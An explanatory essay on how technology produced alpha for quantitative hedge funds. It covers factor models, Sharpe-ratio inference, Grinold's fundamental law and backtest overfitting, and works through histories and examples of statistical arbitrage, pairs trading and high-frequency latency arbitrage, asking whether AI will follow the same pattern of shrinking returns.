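# Quantitative Hedge Funds, Technology and Alpha, and Whether AI Will Follow the Same Pattern

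## What alpha is and how technology can produce it

A hedge fund is a private investment pool, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow money to enlarge its positions and can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A quantitative hedge fund chooses its trades using explicit rules or statistical models that run on computers, whereas people choose them case by case in a discretionary fund. Firms began investing by computer in the late 1960s and have since added bigger datasets, faster networks and, more recently, machine learning and language models. Their aim is alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to common risks does not explain.

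A common reading of that history is that firms profited from each new tool if they adopted it early, profited less as competitors caught up, and kept profiting only if they used it with unusual skill. On that reading, AI should follow the same pattern. Whether it will depends partly on questions that have nothing to do with AI: what counts as alpha, how long a track record has to be before it proves anything, and who loses when a trade wins.

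### Alpha as a remainder

To measure alpha, analysts fit a factor model, a regression that splits a fund's return into payments for common risks and a remainder:

$$R_t - r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 F_{1,t} + \beta_2 F_{2,t} + \dots + \beta_k F_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

$R_t$ is the fund's return in month $t$, and $r_t$ is the risk-free rate, roughly what a short-term government bill pays. Each $F$ is the return on one common risk, or factor; the first is nearly always the return of the whole stock market above the risk-free rate. Each $\beta$ (beta) measures how much the fund's return moves when that factor moves by one percentage point. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of that month's return that the other terms don't explain, and it averages zero. The constant $\alpha$ is what the fund earned on average beyond its compensation for bearing the listed risks.

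Suppose the market beats the risk-free rate by 6% in an average year. One fund borrows enough to hold two dollars of an index fund for every dollar its clients put in. Ignoring fees, it earns 12% above the risk-free rate, with a beta of 2 and an alpha of zero. Another fund earns 5% above it with a beta of 0.5, so the market accounts for 3% and the alpha is 2%. Despite its lower return, only the second fund did something its clients could not have done themselves with a loan and an index fund.

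A fund's measured alpha depends on which factors go into the regression. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, cites work by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French on US equity mutual funds from 1984 through 2006. The average fund had an alpha of about zero before fees. After fees it was between −0.81% and −1.13% a year, depending on whether they controlled for the market alone or also for company size, value (the cheapness of a stock relative to its accounts) and momentum (its recent price trend). A manager who bought cheap stocks before anyone treated value as a factor would have shown alpha in a market-only regression and perhaps none in a later one that controlled for value. Some of what quantitative funds discovered may have stopped counting as alpha in the same way, because it became well known. Kahn also points out that managers use "alpha" both for the return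 they forecast and for the return they got, but the regression measures only the return they got.

### How long it takes to detect skill

Alpha in percent is a poor measure of skill because borrowing inflates it. If the second fund doubles every position with borrowed money, its alpha rises from 2% to 4%, but its swings double too. Investors therefore divide returns by risk. O'Connor's *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* defines the Sharpe ratio as the mean return in excess of cash divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The information ratio is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the error term. For a fund with no factor exposure, the two ratios are equal, and doubling every position changes neither.

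Analysts usually quote both per year. To annualize a monthly ratio, they typically multiply it by the square root of 12, which assumes that a year's average return is twelve times a month's and its volatility √12 times a month's. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that this conversion works when one month's return carries no information about the next, but not in general.

The same square root explains why luck is so hard to rule out. Over $y$ years, the uncertainty in a fund's average annual return is its annual volatility divided by $\sqrt{y}$. Dividing the average by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic, which by convention should reach about 2 before anyone takes a result seriously:

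$$t \approx \text{Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}$$

A fund with an information ratio of 2 reaches an expected t-statistic of 2 in one year, and a fund with a ratio of 1 reaches it in four. A ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years, and 0.2 takes a century. According to Kahn, who works at the asset manager BlackRock, a manager at the 75th percentile typically has an information ratio of 0.5 before expenses, and one at the 90th percentile has 1.0. Even after 16 years, about half of the managers who truly have a ratio of 0.5 would have a t-statistic below 2. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about 32 years, so a manager better than three-quarters of the profession needs most of a career to demonstrate skill.

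Skill is harder to tell from luck when there are many funds. Of 1,000 funds with no skill, about 23 will show a t-statistic above 2 by chance, and those are the ones that advertise. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) argues that inference from Sharpe ratios is still routinely flawed, and the first fault it lists is reporting a ratio without any measure of its statistical significance. The problem is especially severe for a young technology with a short record, because three years of returns can only establish a Sharpe ratio above about 1.15, even if a smaller advantage is real.

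### Who pays

In 1991 the economist William Sharpe divided all investors in a market into passive ones, who hold every security in proportion to its market value, and active ones, who do anything else. Together they own the market, so together they earn its return. Since the passive group earns the market's return, the active group must also earn it on average, before costs. But active investors spend more on research and trading, so the average active dollar must earn less than the average passive dollar after costs. Kahn concludes that an average manager is not good enough, and that evidence on whether skill exists has to come from something other than the average.

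One active investor's alpha is therefore another's loss. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) lists the likely losers: people who must sell because they need cash, institutions whose rules limit what they can hold, pension funds hedging their liabilities, central banks managing a currency, and naive investors who overpay for glamorous stocks. Many of them get something in return. A pension fund that pays a little to shed a risk is buying insurance from the trader who takes the other side. This kind of alpha can last as long as investors have such needs.

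Pedersen also disputes the equality itself. Sharpe's proof assumes a fixed set of securities, but real companies issue shares, buy them back, and enter and leave indexes, so passive investors have to trade too. For example, a passive fund wants the same fraction of every new share issue. When an issue is underpriced, informed investors order heavily, so the passive fund gets fewer shares than it asked for and buys the rest later at a higher price. When an issue is overpriced, informed investors stay away and the passive fund gets its full order. Active investors as a group can therefore beat passive investors before fees. The argument seems logically sound, though Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that manages money actively. He expects the gain to be modest and treats its size as an empirical question. The gain somewhat increases what active funds can earn in total, but it does not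 let them all win at once, and a tool that every active fund owns gives none of them an edge over the others.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why anyone would pay for research if active managers lose on average. In its model, a risky asset will pay $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can learn $\theta$ by paying $c$, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Traders who have paid buy when $\theta$ is high, which pushes up the price, so traders who have not paid can infer something about $\theta$ from the price. They cannot infer it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and moves the price. Without this noise, the price would reveal $\theta$, so nobody would pay to learn it. But then the price would contain no information, and paying would be worthwhile again, so no stable outcome would exist. With noise,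 traders pay to learn $\theta$ until paying and not paying are equally attractive.

That balance has an exact form:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac}$$

The left side is the ratio of the uncertainty left for someone who sees only the price to that left for someone who has bought the information; $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk. When computers make information cheaper, $c$ falls and the ratio moves toward 1. More traders buy the information, prices reflect more of it, and the buyers' advantage over everyone else shrinks to match the lower cost. Better information at the same cost can raise or lower the share of informed traders, because it makes being informed more valuable but also makes prices more informative, which helps the people who pay nothing.

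In the model all traders start out identical and face the same $c$, so the reward for information just covers its cost. Net profit has to come from outside these assumptions. A firm might hold a tool before its rivals have adjusted, or it might get more out of the same data than they can, at a lower cost. Those are the early users and the skilled users of the historical pattern. (The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green later took up the further question of whether the manager or the clients keep the reward of skill.)

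### From small edges to high ratios

In 1989 Richard Grinold, later Kahn's co-author, wrote down a rule that connects forecasting to results:

$$\text{information ratio} \approx \text{skill} \times \sqrt{\text{independent bets per year}}$$

Skill is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and what then happens. When every bet wins or loses the same amount, skill equals the share of bets won minus the share lost. Someone who wins 51% of such bets has a skill of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. With 100 bets a year, the ratio is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and it would take the century mentioned above to tell this person from a coin-flipper. With 10,000 bets a year, the ratio is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0, and one year is enough. The ratio rises because lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel over more bets, even though the forecasts are no better and the average gain per dollar bet is the same.

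Kahn illustrates the point with a casino. An American roulette wheel has 38 slots, and the house wins a bet on even numbers on 20 of them, which gives it an edge of about 5.2%. If the players pooled $2.5 million and bet it on one spin, the casino would have a 47.4% chance of losing $2.5 million. If they bet the same sum over 100,000 spins at $25 each, the casino would earn an average of about 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.32%, a return-to-risk ratio of 16.

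Investors have worse odds. Kahn rates a correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and returns as good and 0.10 as great, which for normally distributed returns means calling the direction correctly 51.6% and 53.2% of the time. Trading costs and rules such as a ban on short selling also prevent investors from acting on every forecast. A later version of the rule therefore multiplies by a transfer coefficient, which is 1 for a portfolio that carries out the forecasts perfectly and lower for a real one. The table below shows Kahn's calculations for four hypothetical managers, with a last column added for the time each would need to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

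| Manager | Skill | Bets a year | Transfer coefficient | Information ratio | Years to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market timer | 0.10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 278 |
| Allocator among stocks, bonds and cash | 0.10 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 133 |
| Global fund trading 25 asset classes | 0.08 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 8 |
| Stock picker following 500 companies | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 7 |

The stock picker is half as good a forecaster as the market timer, but the stock picker's ratio is more than six times as high. Technology can help with each term in the rule.

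Better forecasts raise skill. New data can do this, as can a model that finds relations in old data that simpler methods miss.

Computers are well suited to increasing the number of bets, the number under the square root, because one model can score thousands of stocks as easily as ten. But the number of bets depends on how much new information arrives, not on how many positions the fund holds. Kahn gives the example of a manager who follows 300 stocks and learns something new about 12 of them each week, which makes 12 × 52 = 624 bets a year. To make more bets, a fund has to follow more securities or update its views more often.

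Cheaper or faster trading raises the transfer coefficient and makes more forecasts profitable. Suppose a stock moves up or down 1% a day and a model predicts the direction correctly 51% of the time. The expected gain is 0.02%, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If buying and then selling costs 2 basis points in total, the forecast is worthless, but at 1 basis point it earns an average profit of 1 basis point per round trip. Speed matters because a correct forecast earns nothing once the price has moved. Kahn says his group at BlackRock has come to rely mainly on processing public information faster than the market does.

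The rule overstates the advantage of large operations because it assumes that bets are independent. If the outcomes of the 10,000 bets have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they reduce risk only as well as 99 independent bets would, and the ratio drops from 2.0 back to 0.2. A hundredfold increase in computing would then have added almost nothing. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* reaches a similar result by considering how forecasting skill varies over time. It proposes dividing average skill by the variability of skill, which more bets do not necessarily reduce. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2020) go further in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, using simulations to argue that many portfolios designed on Grinold's theory are unreliable because it leaves out errors in the forecasts' inputs and the constraints funds face in practice. The rule is probably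 too optimistic for building portfolios, but it holds up well enough as a guide to where an edge can come from. An edge is also limited by capacity, because a fund's own trades eventually move prices against it, and by signal decay, the weakening of signals over time.

### Backtests, and how computers manufacture false alpha

Waiting 16 years to judge a strategy is impractical, so quantitative researchers use backtests, which simulate what the strategy would have earned on historical data. The danger is overfitting, in which a strategy matches chance patterns in the data that will not recur. The standard safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that was not used to build the strategy.

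Overfitting is easy. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the best Sharpe ratio a researcher should expect to find among worthless strategies. With one year of data, it is 1.57 for ten variants and, by the same formula, about 3.3 for a thousand. A longer history helps only slowly. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent variants can expect to find a ratio of 1 where the true figure is zero. An out-of-sample test does not fully solve this, because a researcher who tests enough candidates will eventually find one that passes by luck, and outsiders rarely learn how many were tested.

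Kahn estimates that when researchers run about 20 tests on data with no prior reason to expect a pattern, only around 10% of the signals that look good add value on new data. Requiring a sensible explanation before testing raises that to just under 50%, and further checks, such as whether a signal meant to work through earnings does predict earnings, raise it to 75%. Kahn says the inputs are his own guesses, and he was describing his own team's method, but it is hard to dispute that such checks help. Cheap computing lets a firm test more true ideas and vastly more false ones, so whether it leads to alpha or losses depends on how carefully the firm uses it.

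### The argument from history

With these terms fixed, the common reading of quantitative investing becomes an argument with four premises:

1. New tools gave the quantitative funds that used them early alpha.
2. That alpha shrank as the tools spread.
3. The alpha that lasted came from skilled use of the tools.
4. AI resembles the earlier tools in the respects that matter.

Therefore AI will follow the historical pattern: it will pay early users, pay less as it spreads, and pay skilled users longest.

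Economic theory gives good reason to expect returns to shrink as information gets cheaper. Whether the early funds earned alpha or were paid for risks that nobody had yet identified, and whether the surviving funds were skilled, lucky or simply large, have to be tested against return records. Even a perfect historical record could not establish that AI will resemble earlier tools. Those tools helped people place more bets and trade faster, but people supplied the ideas. If AI can supply the ideas too, skilled use of it may no longer give one firm an advantage over its rivals.

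## How computers made statistical arbitrage pay

The claim that new tools gave early quantitative funds alpha rests largely on three organizations: Princeton Newport Partners, a hedge fund that the mathematician Edward Thorp co-founded in 1969; a trading group at the investment bank Morgan Stanley in the 1980s; and D. E. Shaw, a firm that a former member of that group started in 1988. All three used computers before most of their rivals did, but each also had an idea that most rivals lacked, so it is hard to say how much of their profit came from the computers.

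### Warrants and a private formula

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price until a set date. Interviewed by Towle, Baker and colleagues for *Putting the Cards on the Table* (2011), Thorp recalled asking himself in 1967 what a warrant would be worth if investors did not care about risk. His answer was the formula that the economists Black and Scholes published in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973):

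$$W = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

$W$ is the warrant's value, $S$ the share price, $K$ the fixed price, $T$ the years left, $r$ the risk-free rate and $\sigma$ the share's annual volatility. $N(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

If a $20 share has a volatility of 30% and the risk-free rate is 5%, the formula values a one-year warrant to buy the share at $20 at $2.85. If the warrant sells for $2.35, a trader buys 1,000 warrants and sells 624 shares short, because the warrant gains roughly $0.624, or $N(d_1)$, when the share gains $1. Gains and losses from small moves in the share price then nearly cancel, and the trader earns the $500 discount, provided the volatility estimate is right and the trader keeps adjusting the short position. The same method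 works for convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. Thorp's co-author Kassouf explained in *Warrant Price Behavior* that such a bond amounts to an ordinary bond plus an option.

At first the trade barely needed a computer. Kassouf counted 22 actively traded warrants on the American Stock Exchange, few enough to price by hand. Thorp's advantage was the formula, which he called "this tool that nobody else had." Computing mattered more for securities that no formula could price exactly, such as the American put, a right to sell a share at any time before a set date. Thorp programmed a solution in about an hour, then had dinner with Fischer Black, who explained how hard the unsolved problem was. Thorp kept his results to himself. He made no money from the secret, because academics published solutions around 1977, about when the Chicago options exchange began listing the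 puts.

Over 19 years the fund returned 19.1% a year before fees, according to the podcast Chat With Traders (2017), and 15.1% after fees, according to American Scientist. Treasury bills paid about 7.5% a year then, so clients could have earned half of their return without risk. The other half was unusually steady. A listener's notes on a Thorp talk, in Compounding My Interests' *How did Ed Thorp Win in Blackjack and the Stock Market?*, give a volatility of 4.3% a year, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 and a t-statistic near 8. Warrants and convertibles traded thinly, which can make monthly valuations look too smooth, but the true volatility would have to be four times as high to lower the t-statistic to 2.

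Returns were also good in the early years, when the formula was still private. William Poundstone's history of the period, quoted in Moontower's *Fortune's Formula on The Kelly Criterion*, puts the gain from November 1969 through December 1973 at 102.9%, or 18.5% a year, while the Dow Jones average lost 0.5% in total.

These figures seem to come from Thorp himself, and the details vary between accounts, though too little to matter much. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported in *From Blackjack to the Market, He Mainly Loves the Challenge* that the fund had lost money in four of its 219 months, while later accounts count only three losing months over its whole life. The fund wound down after federal prosecutors indicted five partners, though not Thorp, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Math Whiz's Newport Office Untouched by Indictments* in August 1988. Poor returns were not the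 cause. In 1986 the fund's computers cost more than $4 million a year, on equity of $150 million.

### From a shelved signal to a trading business

Statistical arbitrage depends only on a tendency in prices, whereas warrant hedging depended on a contract that tied two prices together. Thorp recounts in his magazine series *Statistical Arbitrage* that in late 1979 his researchers ranked stocks by how much their prices had changed over a recent period, such as two weeks. Over the next few weeks, the stocks that had risen most tended to fall relative to the market, and those that had fallen most tended to rise. In simulations, buying the tenth of stocks that had fallen most and shorting the tenth that had risen most returned about 20% a year. The databases and computers needed for such a test were only just becoming affordable. Thorp shelved the method despite the simulated returns, because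 its results varied more than he was used to.

Gerry Bamberger, a researcher at Morgan Stanley, independently found a steadier version in 1982 or 1983. He divided stocks into industry groups of two to thirteen, and within each group he bought and shorted equal dollar amounts. If the oil price fell, his gains on the oil stocks he had shorted roughly offset his losses on the ones he owned, leaving mostly the reversal effect.

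Thorp says Bamberger got little of the credit and left, while his boss, Nunzio Tartaglia, expanded the operation. WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley Prototype For Automated Arbitrage* described a little-known team of mathematicians, technologists and traders interested in combinatorial optimization, the search for the best choice among a huge number of combinations. David Shaw, a computer scientist who joined in 1986, made many processors work on the data in parallel, according to Institutional Investor's *The Power of Six*.

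In 1985 Bamberger answered an advertisement from Princeton Newport, and they formed a joint venture called BOSS Partners. It used the fund's computer room, which held $2 million of equipment. Thorp reports annualized returns of 25% to 30% in 1985, falling to about 15% in 1987, when Bamberger retired. Thorp's team then replaced the industry groups with factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each stock moves with factors such as the market, interest rates and inflation. The team balanced its long and short positions on all of these factors at once and called the result STAR.

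From January 1988 through July 1989, STAR returned 20.1% a year after fees, while the S&P 500 returned 31.3% a year. But STAR's correlation with the index was −0.04, and its Sharpe ratio after fees was 3.3, which gives a t-statistic of about 4 over the 19 months. At an investor's request, the analytics firm BARRA tested the trading history against 55 industry factors and 13 macroeconomic factors and found almost no exposure to them. Thorp is also the source for BARRA's result, but the test is the closest thing to an outside check on alpha in the early record.

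### A research lab that traded

Shaw left Morgan Stanley in 1988. He told the investor Donald Sussman, "I think I can use technology to trade securities," according to New York Magazine's *How a Misfit Group of Computer Geeks and English Majors* (2018). Thorp's fund had considered backing him with $10 million but already had STAR. Sussman's firm, Paloma Partners, and a few private investors put up $28 million instead.

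Sussman also gave Shaw a year to hire people and do research before trading, according to Shaw's account in *Hedge Fund Hall of Fame*. Shaw's team ran out-of-sample tests on each model, then placed live orders to see whether it could trade at the expected prices without moving the market. Trading began in June 1989. An early employee told Institutional Investor that tripping over a cable could stop trading for ten minutes. Shaw's last publication on trading was probably about connecting Unix computers to electronic trading systems, according to O'Reilly's *The Crackpot as Billionaire*.

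| Operation | Period | Return per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton Newport | 1969–1988 | 19.1% before fees, 15.1% after | Apparently Thorp's own figures |
| BOSS | 1985–1987 | 25–30%, falling to about 15% | Thorp |
| Morgan Stanley group | 1988 | Loss of 6–12% | Rumor that Thorp passes on |
| STAR | Jan. 1988–July 1989 | 25.1% before fees, 20.1% after | Thorp, with BARRA's factor test |
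| D. E. Shaw | 1994 | Nearly 26% after fees | Institutional Investor |
| D. E. Shaw | 1989–July 2013 | 13.6% after fees | The firm's aggregate, in Cantrell and colleagues |

The last figure combines many funds and strategies, and the firm cautions that no investor earned it. Recollections are also unreliable. Thorp writes in *Statistical Arbitrage* that his operation was not trading during the crash of October 1987 and that only simulations showed a profit, but in an interview on Daily Speculations he says it made money that day. The record as a whole supports large early profits, but it covers successful firms, mostly in their own words, and firms that bought computers and failed left few interviews.

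### One pairs trade from start to finish

Gatev, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst (2006), in *Pairs Trading*, turned the Wall Street practice into a fixed rule so that they could test it on past prices. The rule starts by choosing the pairs. It rescales each stock's price, with dividends included, to begin the year at 1, and for every possible pair adds up the squared daily gaps:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{t} (p_{i,t} - p_{j,t})^2$$

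The pairs with the smallest totals moved most closely together. A thousand stocks form 499,500 pairs, which produce about 125 million squared gaps over 250 trading days. A person calculating one per second, day and night, would need four years. An experienced trader could guess that two bank stocks move together, but searching the whole market requires a computer and a clean database of prices.

The rule then measures the normal gap as the standard deviation of the daily gaps over that year. Suppose it is 3% for stocks A and B. The rule opens a trade when the gap exceeds twice that, or 6%.

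Say stock A starts the trading period at $50 and stock B at $40. A rises to $52, up 4%, and B falls to $39, down 2.5%, so the gap is 6.5 percentage points. The trader shorts 750 shares of A and buys 1,000 shares of B, for $39,000 on each side. With a live price feed, a computer can check every pair all day, while someone relying on a newspaper would not see the gap until the next morning. Both orders have to go through at nearly the same moment, or the trader is left with a bet on one stock. Electronic order routing made that practical for hundreds of stocks at once, though not everyone welcomed it. In a piece published by S&P Global, a programmer who worked on Morgan Stanley's system for trading baskets of stocks in 1985 recalls asking the bank's Nasdaq traders to let the system trade automatically at their quoted prices. The head trader swore and refused, because he expected the program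 to trade at his quotes just before prices moved against him.

A few weeks later A is at $53 and B at $42.40, each 6% above its starting price. The gap has closed, so the trader closes both positions. The short position loses $750 because A rose after the trader shorted it, but the long position in B gains $3,400, for a gross profit of $2,650.

The trade involved buying or selling 3,500 shares in all, so a commission of 5 cents a share comes to $175. US stocks then traded in eighths of a dollar, so paying half of a 12.5-cent spread on each share costs another $219. The net profit is $2,256, or 5.8% of the $39,000 on each side, before any fee for borrowing the shares of A.

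Sometimes the gap never closes. If A stays at $52 and bad news takes B to $35, the trader loses $4,394 including costs. Gatev and colleagues close every position after six months, even if the gap remains, and many traders exit sooner. With wins and losses of these sizes, the trader has to win about two-thirds of the time to break even.

Thorp's description of a day in 2000 shows the same logic on a larger scale. His computers continually calculated a fair price for about a thousand stocks and traded when the market price strayed far enough from it. No stock could exceed 2.5% of the long side or 1.5% of the short side. A colleague watched the news for mergers and other events the model didn't cover, and told the computer not to trade the stocks affected. The operation traded 1.5 billion shares a year at an average cost of 0.74 cents a share, or $11 million. At 5 cents a share, trading would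 have cost $75 million. The extra $64 million would have cancelled nearly all of the $68 million that Thorp's reported alpha of 20% earns on the $340 million he was managing.

### Forty years of prices

Gatev and colleagues tested their rule on daily US stock prices from 1962 to 2002. They chose pairs using 12 months of data, traded them for the next six, and repeated the process throughout the sample. The 20 closest pairs earned an average of 1.44% a month when the simulation traded on the day a gap opened, and 0.90% a month, or about 11% a year, when it traded a day later. These are excess returns, because the short sales finance the purchases, and they are before full trading costs. According to the *Pairs Trading* abstract, the profits typically exceed conservative estimates of those costs.

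With the one-day wait, the same portfolio earned about 1.18% a month through 1988 but 0.38% a month from 1989 to 2002. The timing suggests that competition reduced the profits, although Gatev and colleagues found that risk-adjusted returns fell by less.

Almost nobody could have collected the simulation's early profits, which were its highest. Few investors in the 1960s had the data or computers to find the pairs, and US brokers charged fixed commissions until 1975. Hindsight also biases the result upward, because the researchers tested a strategy that they already knew had worked for traders. Later data give a fairer test. The 1999 working paper used data through 1997 and reported returns of up to 12% a year. Adding five more years of prices lowered that figure only to 11%.

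### The machine or the idea

The pattern in prices existed before the computers, so the profit came "from technology" only in the sense that computers made it collectable and, above all, reliable. If the trade above wins 75% of the time, its average profit is $594 with a standard deviation of about $2,880, a ratio of 0.21 per trade. Someone who finds ten such trades a year by hand has an annual ratio of 0.65 and needs about nine years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. A computer that finds 400 independent trades a year raises the annual ratio to 4.1, by Grinold's square-root rule. Without computers the idea would still have made money, but so erratically that few people would have trusted it with much capital.

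Computers produced worse results without a good trading method. Thorp's firm had the computers, the data and the reversal signal in 1979, but it made no use of the signal for about five years because it had no good way to control the risk. Bamberger provided one by grouping stocks by industry. When the returns of his method declined, factor analysis did better on essentially the same equipment. Competition and markets changed too, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is hard to see how hardware alone could explain the improvement. In warrant trading, unlike in statistical arbitrage, the formula mattered more than the computer.

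The early firms had both inputs, and each multiplied the effect of the other, so the profit can't be meaningfully divided between them. The first premise holds in the sense that technology increased profits when combined with the other input, which is a weaker claim than saying that buying the technology was enough.

### Profit or payment for a service

Even so, the return may have been payment for supplying liquidity, meaning a willingness to trade at once when others need to, rather than a reward for spotting errors. Suppose B fell to $39 because a mutual fund had to sell quickly to repay departing clients. The rebound would then compensate the pairs trader who bought B for trading immediately and for risking that the seller knew something the trader didn't. BARRA's test would not have detected this, because industry and macroeconomic factors do not measure the return from supplying liquidity.

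Waiting one day removed more than a third of the simulated return, which gives the objection some support. Part of the lost return was probably never available to anyone, because a stock that last traded at the lower of its two quoted prices looks cheap and seems to recover when the next trade is at the higher one. The rest looks like payment for trading quickly.

Gatev and colleagues also checked whether they had just rediscovered the tendency of recent losers to rebound. They built random pairs for comparison and concluded that the profits from matched pairs had a different source. But they found that the profits of different pairs shared a common factor that conventional measures of risk did not capture. Profits from unrelated pricing mistakes would not rise and fall together. The researchers interpret the return as what traders earn for keeping the prices of similar stocks in line. Traders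 doing this can all lose money at once, as they did in August 2007.

Some of the early profit was surely payment of this kind. It still counts as alpha if the regression has no factor for it. A Sharpe ratio above 3 seems too high to be an ordinary reward for risk, though 19 calm months provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the profit came from supplying liquidity, computers let the early firms provide a service that dealers already sold, at a lower cost. The firms could keep the savings only until enough competitors had the same machines.

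## How faster trading systems earned profits and who kept them

Competitors bought the computers that had made statistical arbitrage profitable, and by the 2000s many firms were competing on how quickly their computers could react. High-frequency trading firms trade in large volumes, hold positions briefly and respond to price changes in a fraction of a second. Most are proprietary firms, which trade their owners' money instead of clients' money as hedge funds do. They have little use for clients' money because each opportunity is too small to absorb much capital.

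Their record is still relevant to the first premise, because that premise is about what a new tool earns, regardless of who owns it. It is also a harder test than the early record of statistical arbitrage, because researchers can measure a firm's speed directly and regulators' data include the firms that lost as well as those that won. If tools always earn less as they spread, the profits from speed should have shrunk as everyone got faster.

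### Picking off a stale quote

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each security. Market makers post offers on both sides and earn the spread between the two prices. The exchange handles incoming messages one at a time, so when two firms want the same offer, the firm whose message arrives first gets it. A firm can therefore profit from public information by acting on it first, which is called latency arbitrage (latency is the delay between a signal and a response). Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied these profits in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

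One such trade links two securities that track the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in the New York area. With invented but realistic prices, it works like this:

1. The index stands at 2,000, and the fund trades at a tenth of that. A market maker offers to buy fund shares at $200.00 and to sell 5,000 of them at $200.01.
2. The futures price in Chicago rises by half a point, which makes each fund share worth 5 cents more.
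3. The news has to travel about 1,200 kilometers. A microwave signal through the air needs about 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and light in a glass fiber needs at least 6. Until the market maker reacts, the offer at $200.01 is stale.
4. A firm with a microwave link gets the news first and buys all 5,000 shares at $200.01.
5. Orders from slower firms find nothing left to buy, and the market maker's request to cancel the offer arrives too late.
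6. Market makers move their quotes to $200.05 and $200.06. At the midpoint, the winner has gained 4.5 cents a share, or $225 before fees.

The market maker has lost the same $225. It would have earned half of the one-cent spread on each share, or $25, from a trade of that size with an ordinary investor, so one stale quote offsets the income from nine such trades. Market makers recover these losses by quoting wider spreads, which all investors pay.

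Giving everyone faster equipment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five firms, one of them the market maker, see the news at the same instant and respond equally fast. The exchange still has to process one message first, and four times out of five it won't be the market maker's. Budish and colleagues therefore propose that exchanges collect orders and execute them together in an auction, for example every tenth of a second, so that arriving a millisecond earlier would rarely matter.

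### Shorter opportunities, similar profits

The median opportunity in this pair lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, which summarizes work by Budish and colleagues. The profit per opportunity stayed about the same. A system that took 50 milliseconds to respond could have caught a typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed one in 2011.

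Reaction time determines who gets the $225 in the example. The amount depends on how far the futures price jumps and how many shares are still on offer at the old price, so having faster rivals does not necessarily change it. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade earned about $75 million a year in total, before costs such as microwave towers. The estimate does not show how many firms shared that money.

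### Who won the races in London

Ordinary market data cannot show who competes for a stale quote, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the list of offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator obtained the records for the study, and they cover 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

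The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. For most races this window was a few hundred microseconds (millionths of a second), and the researchers capped it at 500.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other. Winners most often won by 5 to 10 microseconds, hundreds of times less than the lead microwaves have over fiber between Chicago and New York. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average stock's day but produced about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks.

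The average race was worth only about £2. One second after a race, the winner was losing money about a fifth of the time, mostly because the price had not moved enough to cover the half of the spread the winner had paid. The three most successful firms won about 55% of races, and the top six won 82%. These six also accounted for 87% of race losses, so they were mostly racing one another. Much of the money still came from slower firms. In the most common type of race trade, which made up 34% of the volume, one of the four most aggressive firms took a quote from a firm outside the top six.

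Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolated it from nine weeks on one exchange, although race profits there closely followed trading volume. It leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, so the total across all markets was probably larger.

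### Rank mattered more than speed

The London data cover too short a period to show whether the same firms keep winning. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covers trades in 25 large Swedish stocks on all venues from 2010 to 2014. It identifies 16 high-frequency firms and measures how fast each could respond when another trader accepted one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's response time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10.

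The returns look like alpha. The median firm earned 9% a year on the capital the researchers estimated it needed, and its alpha was also 9% after they controlled for the market, size, value and momentum. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.61. A firm at the 90th percentile had a ratio of 11.1, high enough that about eight trading days of returns would be expected to produce a t-statistic of 2. These figures exclude operating costs, but luck can hardly explain them. Virtu, a trading firm in the sample, reported one losing day in 1,238.

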